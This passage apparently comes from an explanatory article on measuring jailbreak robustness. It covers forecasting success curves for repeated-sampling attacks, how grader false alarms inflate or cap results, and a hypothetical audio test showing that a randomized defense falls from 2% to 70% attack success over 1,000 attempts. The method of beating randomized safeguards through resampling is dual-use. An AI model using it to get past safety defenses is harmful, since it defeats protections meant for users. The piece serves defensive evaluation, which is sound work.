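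The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. One reason, according to Hughes and colleagues, is that their simulation treated any request that had not been jailbroken in the first 1,000 attempts as impossible to jailbreak, although some would have succeeded later. Underestimates are more dangerous for a defender than overestimates because they make the system look safer than it is.

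The researchers tried to correct the forecasts by assigning each request that hadn't been jailbroken yet a small, randomly chosen chance of success. For typed requests, the error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for requests shown as images, the corrected forecasts were 32 points too high on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high on Gemini Pro. How the curve continues depends on the requests that haven't been jailbroken yet, and a short test provides little information about them. A good defense leaves more of these requests, which makes its long-term performance harder to predict.

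A forecast can help testers decide whether a longer run is worthwhile, but it shouldn't replace that run for a service that allows thousands of attempts. Testers also can't reuse a curve fitted to the undefended model, because the defense may change the curve's level and shape.

### How do grading errors build up?

Suppose an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, and the model never gives a harmful answer. If the errors are independent and equally likely for every request, the apparent attack success rate after N attempts is 1 − 0.9999^N. That is 0.01% after one attempt, 9.5% after 1,000 and 51% after 7,200, so grader errors alone would make a safe model seem to fail on about half of all requests.

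Checking the grader on a small sample wouldn't reveal the problem, because a grader with this error rate would have about a 90% chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 harmless answers. Errors probably cluster on certain requests, so the total would rise more slowly, but those requests would look especially easy to jailbreak.

Before reading the flagged answers by hand, Hughes and colleagues used automatic filters to remove common false alarms. To pass, an answer had to be longer than 50 words and differ from the request by more than eight words, and it couldn't contain phrases that showed the model was trying to decode the altered request instead of complying with it.

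False alarms that passed the filters still ended some attacks early, and those requests counted as failures. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the success curve level off at high numbers of attempts, as if the attack had reached a limit. In a test of a defense, the same effect could be mistaken for lasting protection. The researchers suggest that future work fix this by resuming sampling whenever a reader rejects a flagged answer.

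Testers can feasibly read the flagged answers if the grader raises few false alarms. At one false alarm per 10,000 attempts, a run of 1.14 million attempts would produce about 114. But reading flagged answers doesn't catch harmful ones that the grader missed, so testers should also try the grader on answers they already know to be harmful. If it misses half of harmful answers at random, an attack will seem to need twice as many attempts as it really does.

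### One attempt and a thousand

A hypothetical test uses 100 optimized recordings and 100 plainly spoken harmful requests. The model always gives the same answer to identical audio, so any variation in its answers to the same recording comes from the defense. Without the defense, 90 of the optimized recordings jailbreak the model, and it refuses all the plain requests.

The defense draws new random changes for each submission. Against it, 20 of the optimized recordings work 8% of the time, 50 work 0.8% of the time and 30 never work, for an average of 2%. Each plain request has a 0.05% chance of getting a harmful answer. These are the expected attack success rates when the attacker keeps sending the same files:

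| Test | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized recordings, no defense | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Optimized recordings, fixed random numbers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Optimized recordings, new random numbers | 2% | 24% | 48% | 70% |
| Plain requests, no defense | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain requests, new random numbers | 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

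After one attempt, the defense seems excellent, because it has cut the success rate of optimized recordings from 90% to 2%. After 1,000 attempts, 70% of them have worked. The version with fixed random numbers stays at 2%, which shows that the new draws cause the increase. (An attacker who also altered the files could get past the fixed version more often.)

The second problem is with the plain requests, which the model never answered before the defense was added. With the defense, an attacker who sends each of the 100 requests 1,000 times gets harmful answers to 39% of them. A test that sent each request only once would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers.

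A power law drawn through the success rates for optimized recordings at 20 and 100 attempts predicts 75% at 1,000 attempts, close to the true 70%. It predicts 89% at 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is still 70% because the other 30 recordings never work. If the service reliably stopped each attacker after 20 attempts, the relevant success rates would be 24% for optimized recordings and 1% for plain requests.
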